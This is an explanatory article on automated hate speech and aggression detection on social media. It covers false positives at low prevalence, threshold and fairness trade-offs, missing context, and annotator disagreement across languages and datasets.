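# Automated detection of hate and aggression on social media: false positives, annotator disagreement and cultural variation across languages

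## What the systems detect and how they work

Hate speech detection software finds posts that attack people because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another group characteristic, so that a platform can delete them, show them to fewer people or pass them to a human reviewer. The software makes many mistakes, even on ordinary posts. In *AfriHate*, a collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) note that the Hausa word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. Suppose a man in Kano, in the north, tweets "Na gode, aboki" ("thank you, friend"). A detector (any software that marks posts as hateful or aggressive) built around the southern meaning would flag his tweet, and he could lose the post. One built around the northern meaning would miss the word when it is used as an insult, leaving the person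 insulted unprotected. Changing a detector to reduce one of these errors can easily increase the other.

Rights groups and many researchers treat automated detection as a safety problem because a tool meant to protect people also determines, across billions of posts, who may speak. Its errors fall unevenly across languages. Muhammad and colleagues describe parts of the Global South where platforms hardly moderate at all, and others where keyword spotting out of context amounts to censorship. EFF, a US digital rights group, cites a 2025 declaration in which officials of the United Nations and three regional bodies warned that AI moderation "can lead to over-removal, discrimination and censorship". EFF also acknowledges the main benefit of sparing human moderators some of the horrific material. A newer concern is that a blind spot in one large language model can appear on many platforms at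 once. ECNL, a European civil-liberties group, reviewed over 200 papers for *Algorithmic gatekeepers* and reports that most platforms that moderate with such models use pre-built ones.

### Hate, offence, aggression, toxicity

Most definitions agree that hate speech attacks, abuses or threatens people because of a group characteristic. Offensive language covers insults, threats and profanity that do not attack a protected group. For example, calling a referee an idiot is offensive, but calling him vermin because of his religion is hate speech. Many research datasets label each post as hate speech, offensive language or neither, as Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity (2026) explain in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*. Others first label whether a post is offensive, then whether it has a target, and then whether that target is a person or a group.

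Aggression overlaps with both. *Aggression-annotated Corpus of Hindi-English Code-mixed Data* (Kumar, Reganti and colleagues, 2018) defines it as language meant to damage the target's social identity and lower their status. Overt aggression is openly hostile. Covert aggression is indirect and often insincerely polite, as in the paper's example "can an anti-national get bail?", which contains no swear words. In an example from *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a commenter asks a student when the PhD will be finished and how many more years of scholarship will come "out of our tax". Friends who swear at each other in fun use abusive words without being aggressive, and Kumar and colleagues exclude such banter from the category. A filter that looks for swear words would miss these covert examples and wrongly flag the banter.

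Toxicity is the loosest of these terms. It comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the scoring tool Perspective, which defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw's annotators could label a comment toxic for rudeness alone, even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave. They also question whether toxic comments drive people away, citing an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which people spent less time on their feeds when toxic posts were removed. Researchers have still used toxicity scores as if they measured hate speech, which is different and narrower.

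Even when people agree to use the term "hate speech", they can judge the same post differently. Crowd workers labelled the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall" as hateful for HatEval, an English research dataset on hostility to immigrants and women. For *Hate Speech According to the Law*, Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) asked three people with legal or criminological training whether this tweet and 99 others labelled hateful in HatEval were prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. Two of them thought that the call for deportation did not necessarily show a racial motive. The third judged the tweet prosecutable because of its timing, the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border.

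Meta's *Hateful conduct*, the policy for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, would treat the tweet differently again. It bans direct attacks on people over protected characteristics such as race, national origin, religion, caste and disability. It protects migrants only from the most severe class of attack, such as comparisons to insects or wishes for their death. Calls for exclusion belong to a milder class, where the ban does not cover immigration status, and Meta says it allows such calls in political argument about immigration. The tweet would therefore probably stay up on Facebook, unless a reviewer took "them" to mean Mexicans, since the ban on such calls does cover national origin.

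The gap between dataset and law is large. All three experts called only 4 of the 100 tweets prosecutable under Greek law, 9 under Italian law and 8 under UK law, while none of them did so for 48, 58 and 59 tweets respectively. The exact counts deserve little trust because the test was small, the volunteers read translated statutes, and there was no court ruling to check them against. A German case also suggests a gap. Hubenko's *Germany* (2025), a report for the broadcaster DW, describes guests at a bar on the island of Sylt who allegedly sang "foreigners out". A video of it spread online, and prosecutors dropped the case against three people because the slogans did not amount to incitement to hatred. Nowrousian's *Zur Strafbarkeit rechter Propaganda* explains that this offence requires incitement to hatred or violence, or an attack on human dignity, against a part of the population, plus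 intent and a capacity to disturb the public peace, so a hostile remark is not enough, even a polemical one.

Datasets define hate speech differently, even within one language. According to *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), one German dataset's definition includes attacks on people for their political attitudes, and another's lists poor people as a protected group. A detector trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other will make apparent errors that come from the difference in definitions.

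### From score to penalty

Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system that then deletes the post, demotes it or sends it to a human review team. The prediction is a score. As an invented example, the model might give the thank-you from Kano 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the platform automatically deletes posts scoring above 0.95 and sends those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a reviewer, the post waits for review. If the deletion threshold were 0.80, the post would be deleted before anyone looked at it. Setting the threshold is therefore a policy choice about how many legitimate posts to delete in order to remove more abuse.

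A score of 0.83 does not mean an 83% chance that the post is hateful. Perspective's scores, for instance, were based on an assumed even split between toxic and harmless comments, which no real feed resembles. Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers mostly chose thresholds study by study without documenting why.

Meta orders the review queue by how much harm the post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A greeting between two friends ranks low on harm and speed, so it may presumably wait a while. The reviewer may get extra context. Meta's *How review teams work* gives the example of a racial slur that one person uses as an attack and another as self-empowerment. Meta permits the second use where the speaker's intention is clear, and may remove the post where it isn't. Each decision by a reviewer also becomes training material for the software,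 so a reviewer's misreading of *aboki* goes into the training data too.

Under the penalty schedule in Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike on Facebook usually brings a warning. Strikes two to six limit particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from creating any content for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven and the tenth for 30, and Meta can disable the account if the violations continue. Strikes expire after a year, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*, and Meta may count several removals as one strike if it did not notify the user of each. Detection software tends to misread the same words repeatedly, so someone who regularly uses one of them can receive every penalty on the schedule without breaking a rule. The schedule would be reasonable if the software's mistakes fell on users at random.

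The user can appeal, and if Meta finds it was wrong, it restores the post and removes the strike. First-time violators of many policies can also clear the warning by taking a short course, as Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* describes, though someone flagged by mistake might reasonably resent taking it.

More of this process is becoming automatic. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* that it would move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems consistently beat the existing ones in tests. It said that these systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before. Staff still write the rules and make the final decision when someone appeals the loss of an account. However, covering a language does not guarantee accuracy, and a model that accepts Hausa as input can still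 misinterpret *aboki*.

### Word lists, trained classifiers, language models

The simplest detector marks any post that contains a word from a list written by people. Muhammad and colleagues built their lists by asking native speakers, having influencers collect words from their followers through an anonymous form, and borrowing from existing lexicons. They used the lists to search for tweets, so their dataset is a rough test of how reliable such lists are. Most of the Hausa tweets in their pilot were neutral. Even after they added a round in which annotators picked out likely offenders, about 60% of the Hausa tweets in the finished dataset were labeled "neutral" and only 5% "hate". Word lists also cannot distinguish abuse from a report about abuse. For this reason, keyword filters routinely take down documentation of abuses, according to Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation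 and the Risks to Free Expression*.

To build a trained classifier, developers usually start with a model already trained on general text, then train it on thousands of posts with labels such as "hate" or "neutral" until its output matches the labels. HateBERT, one of the models that Korre and colleagues tested, had extra training on more than a million posts from communities that Reddit had banned. Unlike a word list, a classifier can take a whole sentence into account, but it also learns whatever patterns its training examples contain. In Jigsaw's early evaluation of its own system, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, probably because the word "gay" appeared in the training comments mostly in insults.

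A large language model can instead judge a post against a written policy that the developer includes in the prompt. To change the policy, the developer edits the prompt, whereas a classifier would need new labels. Some language models, called guard models, are trained specifically to judge whether a text is unsafe. The policy can also follow legal definitions. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a German competition, has several models vote on whether a tweet meets the criminal code's definition of insult, malicious gossip or defamation. Its definitions exclude impolite language that refers to no specific person. The team also used a language model to write additional training tweets.

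A written rule doesn't settle every case. German law weighs honour against free expression, and *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), another entry, breaks this weighing into steps, under which an insult meant only to defame is punishable but a contribution on a matter of public interest usually isn't. The competition still accepted only true or false as an answer.

It is also unclear how much the model uses the rule. Korre and colleagues asked two language models from 2024 to place each of their 100 tweets on a four-step scale from "not prosecutable" to "prosecutable", with and without the text of the law in the prompt. Adding the law reduced the average error in three of the six pairings of model and country and increased it in the other three. With the law, the average error was between 1.07 and 1.94 steps, while answering "not prosecutable" every time would have given an average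 error of about 0.7. Worked examples in the prompt helped a good deal, and much stronger models have since replaced these two, so the figures don't show how well current models perform. They are still a reason to test whether a detector follows its policy.

### Where the "correct" answer comes from

All of these systems need posts labelled by people, called annotators, for training, testing or both. In *AfriHate*, three or four native speakers labelled each tweet as hate, abusive or neutral. The dataset records the majority label, which two out of three or three out of four annotators chose. Most projects discard the minority labels, but Muhammad and colleagues also published the individual labels.

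*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that ties among four annotators are resolved as "hate" in five of the languages (Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yorùbá). If two native speakers label a tweet hateful and two label it neutral, the reference label is "hate", and a detector that labels it neutral is marked wrong even though half the annotators chose the same label.

Whether a detector's output counts as correct also depends on whom the developer hired as annotators. After a win in 2020 the Uruguayan footballer Edinson Cavani, then at Manchester United, answered a message of congratulations on Instagram with "Gracias negrito". England's Football Association found the words insulting and abusive, with a reference to race, and imposed a three-game ban and a £100,000 fine. Uruguay's academy of letters replied that *negrito* is a common endearment there, among couples and between parents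 and children, according to The42, an Irish sports site. The Independent's *Uruguayan academics criticise FA over Edinson Cavani ban* quotes the academy's accusation that English football lacked "cultural and linguistic knowledge". The case involved no software, but a detector trained on labels from one of these two bodies would be mistaken by the standard of the other.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a platform tests a detector on 100 posts, of which annotators have labelled 20 hateful and 80 harmless. The platform can count the detector's errors by comparing its decisions with those labels.

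| | Detector marks it | Detector leaves it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful post | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless post | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Suppose a detector checks 100 posts, 20 of them hateful, and marks 25 as hateful, 15 of them correctly. The 10 harmless posts it marked are false positives, and the 5 hateful posts it missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of marked posts that are hateful, 15 out of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the detector marked, 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it marked, 10 out of 80, or 12.5%.

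People often confuse precision, the share of removals that are correct, with the false-positive rate, the share of harmless posts that are marked. Precision matters to someone whose post has just been removed, while the false-positive rate matters to someone about to post something harmless. Plain accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is less useful than either. This detector classifies 85 of the 100 posts correctly, but a detector that never marked anything would get 80 right.

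Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts "enforcement precision" at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, averaged across all countries and all of Meta's rules. By Meta's own measure, about one Facebook action in eleven was therefore a mistake. The figure doesn't measure missed abuse, and a global average can hide a much higher error rate in a particular language.

If a stricter threshold makes the detector flag only 10 posts, 9 of them hateful, precision rises to 90% and the false-positive rate falls to about 1%, but recall drops to 45%, and 11 hateful posts stay up. Since any single threshold is somewhat arbitrary, researchers often report average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. They sort the posts from highest score to lowest, calculate the precision down to each hateful post, and take the mean. If a list has three hateful posts,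 in places 1, 2 and 5, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the average precision is about 87%. A detector that scored posts at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful posts in the test, which is about 20% for the 100 posts above and far less for an ordinary feed, where hate is much rarer.

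## Why rare hate and missing context produce false positives

In the test above, 20 of every 100 posts were hateful. Hate is far rarer in an ordinary feed, and that alone can mean that most of the posts flagged by even a fairly good detector are not hateful.

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average of 0.29% of posts were hateful across eight languages on Twitter, now X. At that rate, a million posts would include 2,900 hateful ones and 997,100 harmless ones. A detector with 80% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would flag 2,320 of the hateful posts and 19,942 of the harmless ones, a precision of about 10%. If the platform deleted every flagged post, about nine in ten deletions would be mistakes, and 580 hateful posts would still be up.

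With the same recall and false-positive rate, this detector would have a precision of about 91% on a test where a fifth of the posts were hateful. A precision figure therefore means little unless the developer gives the share of hateful posts in the test. Research datasets usually contain a lot of hate because researchers seek it out.

To reach 90% precision on the million posts at the same recall, the detector could wrongly flag only about 258 harmless posts, a false-positive rate of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

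Most harmless posts are easy to classify, which makes this problem more manageable than it sounds. *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook researchers, gives the example of "Happy birthday!", which no moderation system would remove. If only one harmless post in 100 resembled hate, the detector would have about 10,000 difficult posts to judge, and it could wrongly flag one in 39 of them and still reach 90% precision. The difficulty therefore depends on how many harmless posts in a feed resemble hate. Twitter has many, since insults and profanity are several times as common there as hate.

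Rarity also makes missed hate hard to count. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) notes that an auditor can estimate precision by checking a sample of marked posts, but estimating recall means searching through everything the system left up. In the example, the 580 missed posts are among 977,738 unmarked ones, so an auditor who read 50,000 unmarked posts would expect to find about 30 of the missed ones.

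### Why a weak detector can still help reviewers

A detector with 10% precision shouldn't delete posts by itself, but it can be used to choose posts for human reviewers. Reviewers would find about 65 hateful posts among 22,262 chosen at random, compared with 2,320 among the 22,262 that the detector marked. With human review, a wrong mark takes a reviewer a few seconds to dismiss, and the user keeps the post.

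Scores used to choose posts for human review need not be accurate as probabilities, as long as hateful posts score higher than most harmless ones. In the 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that gave both high precision and high recall, but about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At that rate, reviewers could find about half the hateful posts in a million by reading the 32,000 with the highest scores.

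Reading 32,000 posts would still take 120 people an eight-hour day. That estimate uses the audit's deliberately cautious assumptions of three reviewers for each tweet and 100 tweets an hour for each reviewer. Reviewers can get more from that time by starting with the posts people are seeing. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets in the audit got no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while about 11% of all the hateful tweets got 80% of the engagement. The researchers therefore ranked tweets by hate score and early engagement together.

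Human reviewers also make mistakes, and because hate is rare, even a low error rate can produce many false positives. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of hateful posts and mislabels 5% of harmless ones as hateful. Of the 22,262 marked posts, this reviewer would delete 2,088 hateful posts and 997 harmless ones, for a precision of 68%. A majority vote of three such reviewers would raise precision to about 94%, but only if they made their mistakes independently. Three reviewers from southern Nigeria might all misread a northerner's *aboki*, and a vote wouldn't correct that mistake.

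### Which kinds of equal treatment are incompatible

Platforms could try to treat languages or countries equally by giving each the same precision, recall or false-positive rate. If hate is more common in one language or country than in another, they generally can't equalize all three.

The reason is arithmetic. Let *p* be the prevalence, meaning the share of all posts that are hateful. Out of *N* posts, *pN* are hateful, and the detector correctly marks recall × *pN* of them. For each correct mark there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones: at a precision of 25%, for example, three wrong marks for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong marks, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* harmless posts gives the false-positive rate:

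false-positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) applies this identity to a dispute about COMPAS, software that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be in the high-risk group. The developer answered that a high-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Both claims were correct, because when prevalence differs between groups and precision is equal, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both match.

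The prevalence of hate speech also varies by country. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 1.7% of tweets from India and 0.2% of tweets from Kenya are hateful. The table shows what happens when a platform equalises any two of the three measures.

| What the platform makes equal | India (1.7% hateful) | Kenya (0.2% hateful) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 50%, recall 50% | False-positive rate 0.86% | False-positive rate 0.10% |
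| Recall 50%, false-positive rate 0.86% | Precision 50% | Precision 10% |
| Precision 50%, false-positive rate 0.10% | Recall 6% | Recall 50% |

In the first row, a harmless post from India is over eight times as likely to be deleted as one from Kenya. In the second, nine out of ten deletions in Kenya are mistakes. In the third, 94% of the hate in India stays up. A detector that never flagged harmless posts would avoid this conflict, but none exists.

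The size of the conflict depends on how hate is defined. When the same research group relabelled tweets under Twitter's own policy, which doesn't protect political groups, prevalence was about 0.56% for India and 0.20% for Kenya. The figures in the first row would then be 0.28% and 0.10%.

The identity also shows that a low false-positive rate can result from poor detection. A detector that cannot process Hausa and flags nothing in it has a false-positive rate of zero. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) therefore warns that an evaluation which counts only false positives can make a detector seem fairest in the language it handles worst.

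Bakalar and colleagues think that platforms should delete posts above the same probability of breaking the rules for every group, rather than try to equalise error rates. The platform would set this cut-off by deciding how bad a wrongful deletion is compared with a missed attack. If a wrongful deletion is ten times as bad, the cut-off is 10/11, or about 91%, because above that point leaving a post up does more expected harm than deleting it. To equalise false-positive rates, the platform would usually have to be more lenient towards the group that posts more abuse, as if abuse from that group did less damage. A group could also lower its false-positive rate by posting more harmless messages, such as birthday greetings, without any change in how the detector treats its contested posts.

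The birthday point seems to me a good objection to relying on the false-positive rate alone, but the rate still matters to a user who wants to know how risky it is to post. The argument for a common cut-off also assumes that errors do equal harm everywhere, but a missed call to violence may do more damage in a country close to civil conflict. Bakalar and colleagues accept different cut-offs in such cases, provided the platform chooses them openly.

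### One threshold, different meanings

Using the same cut-off in every language only works if a given score means the same thing in each. A score is calibrated if, among posts that score 0.80, 80% really are hateful. Suppose that holds in English, but only 20% of Hausa posts scoring 0.80 are hateful. A platform that deletes everything scoring 0.80 or higher would then apply a much harsher standard in Hausa, where four out of five posts at the cut-off are not hateful. Bakalar and colleagues call the 0.80 the decision threshold and the share of posts at that score that break the rules the implied threshold. To compare implied thresholds, a platform has to label a sample of posts near the cut-off in each language, which is hard where it has few competent reviewers.

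*Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on a translation system, reports this problem with a toxicity classifier. It subtracts the classifier's typical score on harmless sentences in each language, then sets thresholds to give a false-positive rate of about 5%. This corrects for a classifier that scores everything in a language high, but it doesn't show what share of the posts flagged at the new threshold are hateful. A 5% rate is tolerable for comparing translations, but it would wrongly flag nearly 50,000 of the million posts discussed above.

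A well-calibrated score can still produce different false-positive rates for groups with different prevalences. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and a threshold of 0.50, where the false-positive rate is 26.7% for a group with 50% prevalence and 9.3% for a group with 30% prevalence.

### What the text leaves out

Missing context would cause errors even if hate were common and every score were calibrated. If 100 people post the same sentence containing a slur, 60 of them to attack a group and 40 as a joke among its members, a detector that reads only the sentence has to give all 100 posts the same score, however large the model or its training set. Deleting them all wrongly removes 40 jokes, and leaving them all up misses 60 attacks.

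Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) argue in *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* that this is a general problem, because most platform rules and legal definitions of abuse depend on someone's state of mind, usually the speaker's. Instagram's guidelines, for example, allowed users to share hate speech to challenge it if they made that intent clear. But TikTok's definition covered content that "intends to or does attack" a protected group, so a moderator could apply it to an attack without proving intent.

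The speaker's identity also matters. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) studied reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use without hostility. People were generally less likely to call a post hate speech if they assumed its author belonged to that group, though the b-word was an exception. The audience and the conversation matter too. One high-scoring tweet in *HateDay* was a reply that read "illegal migrants, they say it themselves". Whether it is hateful depends on who "they" are and what the other person had said.

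These cases differ from those in which a classifier misreads text that is clear on its own. Wang and colleagues also cite ToxicBERT, an open-source classifier, which flagged "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. The mention of dishes shows that this is a joke, so a better model could classify it correctly from the text alone.

Missing context also affects the training labels. Of the 42 abuse datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 20 mentioned intent in their annotation instructions and 15 gave annotators any context, such as the surrounding conversation. Without this information, annotators had to guess, and a detector trained on their labels learns those guesses.

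How much context would help is less clear. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) rechecked posts that the social network Bluesky had labelled as harmful, without looking at the threads they came from. They agreed with Bluesky on 90.9% of standalone posts but only 71.5% of replies, and often noted that they needed more context. But replies also carried more of the contentious labels, such as "rude", on which the researchers agreed with Bluesky about half the time. Among posts labelled "intolerant", Bluesky's term for discrimination against protected groups, agreement was slightly higher for replies (68%) than for standalone posts (61%, from just 23 posts). Differences in labels, rather than missing context, may therefore explain much of the overall gap.

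### Context that platforms already hold

Platforms can see far more than the text of a post, including the thread, the user's earlier posts, whom the user follows and whether the user talks to the other person every day. *HateDay* notes that outside researchers lack this information, so tests on bare tweets may understate what a platform's own system could do. Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model could look up a user's relevant past interactions before judging a post. For the man in Kano, a few earlier exchanges with the same friend would probably show what *aboki* meant.

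Data about users' relationships and past behaviour gives clues about intent, but those clues can mislead. Two people who have been friendly for years can fall out, and a user whom the software has wrongly penalised before may look like a habitual offender. Wang and colleagues note that more context may also make annotators disagree more, because they can interpret it differently.

Using context to avoid false positives can also intrude on privacy. Reading a thread to judge one reply seems a modest intrusion, especially if the thread is public. Judging a reclaimed slur by its speaker is much more invasive, since the platform would have to know or guess, for instance, whether the user is gay. Bakalar and colleagues say that platforms rarely collect or infer race, religion or sexual orientation, and that inferring them is likely to multiply the errors in assigning people to groups. A wrong guess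 could lead the platform to remove a gay user's harmless post, while a correct guess stored in a database could endanger the user in a country that criminalises homosexuality.

Wang and colleagues also propose asking users why they are posting. This does not require a record of users' past and gives them a moment to reconsider, but someone who means harm can lie.

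## How far people who label posts disagree

Annotators who have to guess at the conversation around a post will often guess differently, and raw agreement, the percentage of posts given the same label, hides this. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 posts and each mark 10 as hateful, but only 5 of those are the same posts. Their raw agreement is 99%, because they both marked 5 posts and both left 985 alone. Two people marking 10 posts each at random would still agree on about 98%, because both would leave almost every post unmarked.

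Chance-corrected measures subtract this free agreement. The usual one for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 1,000 posts as hate and differ on 10 posts, so they agree on 99%. Kappa adjusts this figure for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than guessing. Chance agreement here is 0.01 × 0.01 for posts both would mark, plus 0.99 × 0.99 for posts both would leave unmarked, or 98.02%. Kappa is therefore (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), about 0.5. If each annotator had marked 500 posts and they still differed on 10, the same 99% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.98.

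A kappa of 0.5 also limits how well a test can measure a detector's accuracy. If the first annotator's labels served as the answer key, the second annotator would score 50% precision and 50% recall, so a detector with the same scores might be no worse than a person.

Krippendorff's alpha measures the same thing for any number of annotators, and for graded scales as well as yes-or-no labels. It is also about 0.5 in the example. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (Ross, Rist and colleagues, 2017) cites Krippendorff's recommendation of at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable. Agreement on hate and aggression is often well below both thresholds.

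### A definition that did not help

To build a German dataset of hate speech about refugees, Ross and colleagues searched Twitter in early 2016 for hashtags such as #RefugeesNotWelcome. They removed replies, links, pictures and anything they couldn't understand, which left 541 tweets. Six researchers who knew the existing definitions of hate speech labelled the tweets in pairs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.38.

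The team then gave 20 of these tweets to 56 internet users. The users said whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and they rated how offensive it was on a six-point scale. Twenty-five of them saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the two groups and three questions, and the definition didn't consistently raise it.

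Users who saw Twitter's definition wanted to ban 32.6% of the tweets, compared with 17.6% among those who didn't. Users who saw the definition gave the same answer to the hate question and the ban question in all but 18 of 500 cases. Ross and colleagues take this as a sign that people had partly adopted the definition as their own view, but users may just have seen a ban as the obvious consequence of breaking Twitter's rule.

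The two groups agreed with each other much more than the individuals within them did. Across the tweets, the share of one group that called a tweet hate speech correlated at 0.895 with the share of the other. A panel of 25 or 30 people therefore gives a fairly stable rating of how hateful a tweet seems, even though any two members often disagree. Ross and colleagues suggest collecting many labels per post and training detectors to predict a degree of hatefulness. Most datasets use panels of three to five people, whose ratings are much less stable.

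The study was small, and its tweets came from hashtags that people use as insults, so it probably included few easy cases. Its labellers worked from a one-paragraph definition, without training or worked examples. Agreement can be much higher. *From Languages to Geographies* reports kappas of 0.68 to 0.78 between two experts who labelled offensive German statements, their severity and their targets.

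### The trouble with covert aggression

Indirect hostility should be harder to agree on than open abuse, and the Indian aggression datasets are the best place to check this. Kumar and colleagues had annotators label Hindi and English posts as overtly aggressive, covertly aggressive or non-aggressive. In a first trial, four annotators labelled about 500 posts and reached an alpha of 0.49. The team then defined the categories more strictly and ran a second trial with 77 crowd workers and about 1,100 posts. The team reported agreement "slightly above 72%" and treated this as a large improvement.

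The 72% figure appears to be a raw percentage, so it isn't directly comparable with an alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. If the three labels were equally common, chance would produce 33% agreement, and 72% would correspond to a kappa of 0.58. If one label covered 60% of the posts and the others 20% each, chance would produce 44% agreement, and the kappa would be 0.50. The stricter guidelines may have helped a little or not at all.

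The labelling guidelines blur the line between overt and covert aggression. Kumar and colleagues say that satire often counts as covert aggression, yet their example of overt aggression is a sarcastic comment telling a student politician that his side had fought 31 seats in a Delhi election, won "freedom" by 51 votes in all, and done amazingly. Apart from a mocking nickname, the comment expresses its hostility only through irony. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* repeats this example and adds another, a complaint that the BJP, India's ruling party, brags about Hindu nationalism but can't secure equality among Hindus. Many readers would call that ordinary political criticism. A platform that deleted everything marked by a detector trained on such labels would be deleting criticism of the government.

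Annotators of the 2018 corpus had to mark a post as non-aggressive if it was in a language other than Hindi or English, or if they didn't understand it. This rule must have produced wrong labels, because a threat in Bengali, for example, would have been labelled non-aggressive.

The corpus became the basis of a competition at TRAC, a 2018 workshop on trolling, aggression and cyberbullying. Kumar, Ojha and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarking Aggression Identification in Social Media*, report that 30 teams submitted systems. The competition used a weighted F-score, which combines precision and recall for each label and averages the results, giving more weight to more common labels. The best systems scored 0.64 on Facebook comments in both English and Hindi. On tweets, which the teams had not trained on, the best scores were 0.60 in English and 0.50 in Hindi.

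*Hater-O-Genius Aggression Classification using Capsule Networks (2021)* lists the English Facebook test set as 630 non-aggressive comments, 144 covertly aggressive and 142 overtly aggressive. A program that answered "non-aggressive" every time would have scored 0.56, so even 0.64 is less impressive than it seems. But some of the systems' apparent errors may have been mistakes in the labels, because the organisers conceded, after complaints from participants, that some labels looked "highly implausible".

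*RiTUAL-UH at TRAC 2018 Shared Task* (2018) reports that about 60% of the competition's Hindi training data was code-mixed, meaning that it combined Hindi and English, and that only 26% was in Devanagari, the standard Hindi script. In the full corpus, most code-mixed posts were aggressive and most English ones were not. A classifier could therefore learn to treat code-mixing itself as a sign of aggression and flag harmless posts by the many Indians who write that way.

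ComMA, the later dataset, has about 15,000 comments in Meitei (spoken mainly in Manipur, in north-eastern India), Bangla, Hindi and English. Annotators labelled aggression, gender bias and religious ("communal") bias. In the first round, alpha for aggression was 0.28 in Meitei, 0.41 in Bangla and 0.42 in Hindi. The annotators then discussed their differences and the team revised the guidelines. Agreement was much higher in a second round on about 200 comments per language. Alpha ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 across the Hindi categories, from 0.27 to 0.75 across the Meitei ones, and from 0.66 to 0.81 across the Bangla ones apart from caste bias, which was 0.49.

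This is the best evidence here that guidelines and discussion can raise agreement, but the agreement is hard to interpret because the annotators discussed their decisions with each other as they worked. The team intended these discussions to change how the annotators judged posts. Two or three colleagues who reach a common view this way will agree with each other, but a new annotator or a user in Imphal may not share that view.

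In the competition built on ComMA, systems scored lowest on aggression, but that was also where they improved most over giving every comment the same label. The best official scores on the combined test set were 0.539 for aggression, 0.767 for gender bias and 0.834 for communal bias (Kumar, Ratan and colleagues, 2021, *ComMA@ICON*). For labels like these, the score (micro-F1) equals the share of comments that a system labels correctly. Always answering "overtly aggressive" would have scored 0.41 on aggression. Always answering "no" would have scored about 0.72 on gender bias and 0.80 on communal bias, because most test comments had neither. Even the best system for aggression mislabelled nearly half of the comments.

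Covert aggression probably accounts for some of those errors. It made up 38% of the Meitei test comments, 25% of the Bangla ones and 8% of the Hindi and English ones. The best aggression scores were lower where covert aggression was more common, at 0.48 for Meitei, 0.52 for Bangla and 0.63 for Hindi and English. Three languages are too few to prove much, and the Hindi systems also had more training data.

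The organisers examined the 387 cases where every system got the aggression label wrong. They attributed 215 to overgeneralisation. For example, the systems marked a harmless Hindi comment, which said that English speakers should write "mandir" because "temple" sounds odd, as overtly aggressive because comments mentioning temples in this dataset often were. The organisers attributed another 86 to missing context, which affected sarcastic comments and replies that make sense only beside the comment they answer.

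### Disputes over where hate begins

Annotators can also agree that a post is nasty but disagree about whether it is hate speech. HateXplain, a widely used English dataset, has about 20,000 posts, and three crowd workers labelled each one as hateful, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) report that the workers were not unanimous on 48.7% of the training posts. On 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), the workers split only between "hateful" and "offensive".

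Disputes over whether a post was hateful or merely offensive made up 43% of the total, compared with the third or so expected if disputes had fallen evenly on the three possible pairs of labels. In the other 57%, at least one worker saw nothing wrong with the post. Which disputes matter most depends on the platform's rules. A platform that deletes hate speech but leaves insults up has to distinguish hateful posts from offensive ones, while one that deletes both is affected more by disputes over whether a post is harmful at all.

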